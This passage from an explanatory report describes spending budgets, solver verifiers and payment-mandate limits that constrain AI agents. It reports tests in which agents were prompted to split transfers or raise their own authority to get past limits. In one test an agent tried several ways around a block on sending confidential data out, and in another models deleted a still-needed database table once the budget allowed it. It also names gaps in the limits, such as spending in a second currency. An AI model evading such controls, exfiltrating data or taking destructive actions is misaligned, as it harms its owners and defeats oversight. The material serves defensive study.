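Chen gives conditions under which the charges also limit real losses. For each action *s*, let *αₛ* be the largest acceptable chance that the loss exceeds the charge, given everything that has happened so far. If these chances add up to no more than *α*, then:

P(total loss ≤ total charges at every step) ≥ 1 − *α*

This is because the total loss can exceed the total charges only if at least one action's loss exceeds its own charge. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for each action.

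If an owner accepts a 5 percent risk over 1,000 actions and divides it equally among them, each charge may fall short of its loss at most once in 20,000 cases. Few companies have enough records of any one type of action to check this. The formula does not require losses to be independent, but each charge must be right for current conditions, including on a day when prices jump and suppliers stop accepting returns.

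The guarantee is therefore strongest for plain payments. If the budget is charged the full amount that leaves the account, the money lost cannot exceed the charge, and nobody has to estimate a probability. The drawback is that refundable purchases use up as much of the budget as final ones.

### A solver that checks split transfers

Wu and colleagues use a more general verifier that can check several rules at once. In their payment test, the software tracks the total the agent has sent (initially 0), the daily limit (initially 500) and the agent's level of authority (initially 1). The total may never exceed the limit, and the limit may differ from 500 only if the agent's authority is at least 10.

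The agent must state each action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount. Ordinary code translates this into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the formula, the current figures and the rules can all be true together. If the rules limit the total to 500 and an agent that has already sent 350 requests another 300, the new total would be 650. The solver finds the contradiction, and the software refuses the second transfer.

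The proof is again by induction. The starting figures satisfy the rules, and the software carries out only actions that keep them satisfied.

Wu and colleagues prepared 90 tasks. In 30, they told the agent to get past the limit by splitting transfers; in another 30, they encouraged it to change the limit or raise its own authority; and the remaining 30 were legitimate payments. They ran the tasks with five AI models; a sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. They compared the solver with rules that check one action at a time and with a language model that judges each action.

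| Check | Attacks stopped | Legitimate tasks refused | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for single actions | 50% with four models, 98% with the fifth | None | 0.001 milliseconds |
| Language model as judge | 43% to 100%, depending on the model | None with four models, 7% with the fifth | 15 seconds |
| Solver | 100% | None | 0.44 milliseconds |

The proof predicts the solver's perfect score, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. A simple running total would have done as well on the split transfers. A solver is more useful when rules affect one another, for example when an agent might raise its authority, use that authority to change the limit, and then make the payment.

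The proof assumes that the stated action matches what really happens, that the agent has no other way to act, and that it cannot alter the rules. The test made the first assumption easy to meet by allowing only two or three kinds of action. Matching an open-ended task to such a format is much harder, and Wu and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem. They also note that the solver can enforce only rules that somebody has written, and they consider the method better suited to a short list of absolute prohibitions than to broad business rules.

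### Spending limits in agent-payment systems

Companies publish specifications and software for payments by agents, and several include a running total. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later handed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in. A user who will not be present for a purchase signs an "open mandate" that sets conditions for the agent. The agent later signs a "closed mandate" for a particular purchase, and the company that provides the payment credentials checks it against those conditions.

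These conditions can include a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, and limits on how often and how many times the agent may use the mandate. For example, a user could allow payments of up to $100 each and $250 in total. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, checking the budget requires a record of the mandate's earlier uses. A signed document cannot record its own uses, so the company that checks the mandate must keep that record.

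AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that the agent cannot approve several purchases with one permission. But this rule relies on the agent's side to follow it, and AP2's security model treats the agent as a potential attacker. So the budget is reliable only if someone outside the agent's side tracks the total spent. Farigate, a small vendor of software that checks agents' payments, records AP2's budget and frequency conditions but does not yet enforce them.

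Other systems differ in what they count:

| System | Limit on one payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Optional range | Optional budget, which the checking company must track |
| Coinbase | Optional maximum | Optional maximum over a moving window, in one currency or token |
| Dakota | Maximum per payment | Limits over a window, both shared and for each payee |

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, requires developers to choose one asset for each cumulative limit, because its software cannot add up different assets in their basic units. An agent with dollars and euros could therefore get around a limit on one by spending the other. Developers can prevent this by allowing only one asset or by giving each its own limit.

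The payments company Dakota checks its limits at the moment of payment and counts its customers' fees toward them. A $100 payment with a $10 fee therefore uses $110 of the allowance. Dakota warns that users often confuse the shared limit with the per-payee limit, which gives each payee a separate allowance.

Changing a limit can also reset the running total by accident. Dakota's users previously had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit, which gave the agent a fresh budget. They can now amend the mandate and keep the running total. If an agent has spent $9,000 of $10,000 and the owner raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left.

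None of these totals can include payments that an agent makes through a different company. EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, has proposed a shared service that would track a mandate's status, including for cumulative spending limits, across all the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. This could give an agent's card payments under the same mandate one running total, though it would leave out payments under other mandates. No one has such a total for cash deposits at different banks.

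### Actions without a money value

When an action can do more than financial harm, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest giving it several charges, such as one for money, one for lost data and one for downtime. The software would approve the action only if every charge fitted within its budget, and the proof would apply to each budget separately. They have not tested this, and somebody would still have to decide how much lost data a deletion represents.

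Chen instead sorts actions into seven classes and gives the riskier ones a safer substitute:

| Class | What the software does if the charge does not fit |
|---|---|
| Reading data, adding data, small payments | Nothing, because these carry no charge in the basic design |
| Changing data | Shows the changes without making them |
| Destroying data | Records the proposal |
| Large payments | Prepares a draft for a person to approve |
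| Commitments to outsiders, such as emails or bookings | Passes the request to a person |

In one test, three AI models had to remove a database table that looked unused but was still needed. Deleting it carried a charge of about 6,360. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the deletion in every run. With 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third did so in two. For a single destructive action, the budget either blocked the action or allowed it, so raising it to 6,500 gave the models permission to delete the table, even if the operator didn't realize it.

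Where a price makes little sense, an operator can use Bouke's formula to limit the number of steps instead. If the operator changes the limit, they have to estimate the probabilities again, because the agent may behave differently when it has more steps left.

When actions are harmful only in combination, the software can record that one of them has occurred instead of keeping a total. Wu and colleagues tested this with an agent that tried to copy confidential data from an internal network to the internet. The software allowed the agent to read the data but then marked the session, and a rule barred the marked session from connecting to the internet. The agent tried several ways around the rule and gave up in the twelfth round. This was one run with one model, but the result follows from the rules if the agent has no other connection.

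The same method would work for the contractor whose account can read the payroll files. The software could mark the account on Monday and on Thursday refuse it permission to send files outside the company. Somebody would first have to realise that the two permissions are dangerous together and write the rule.
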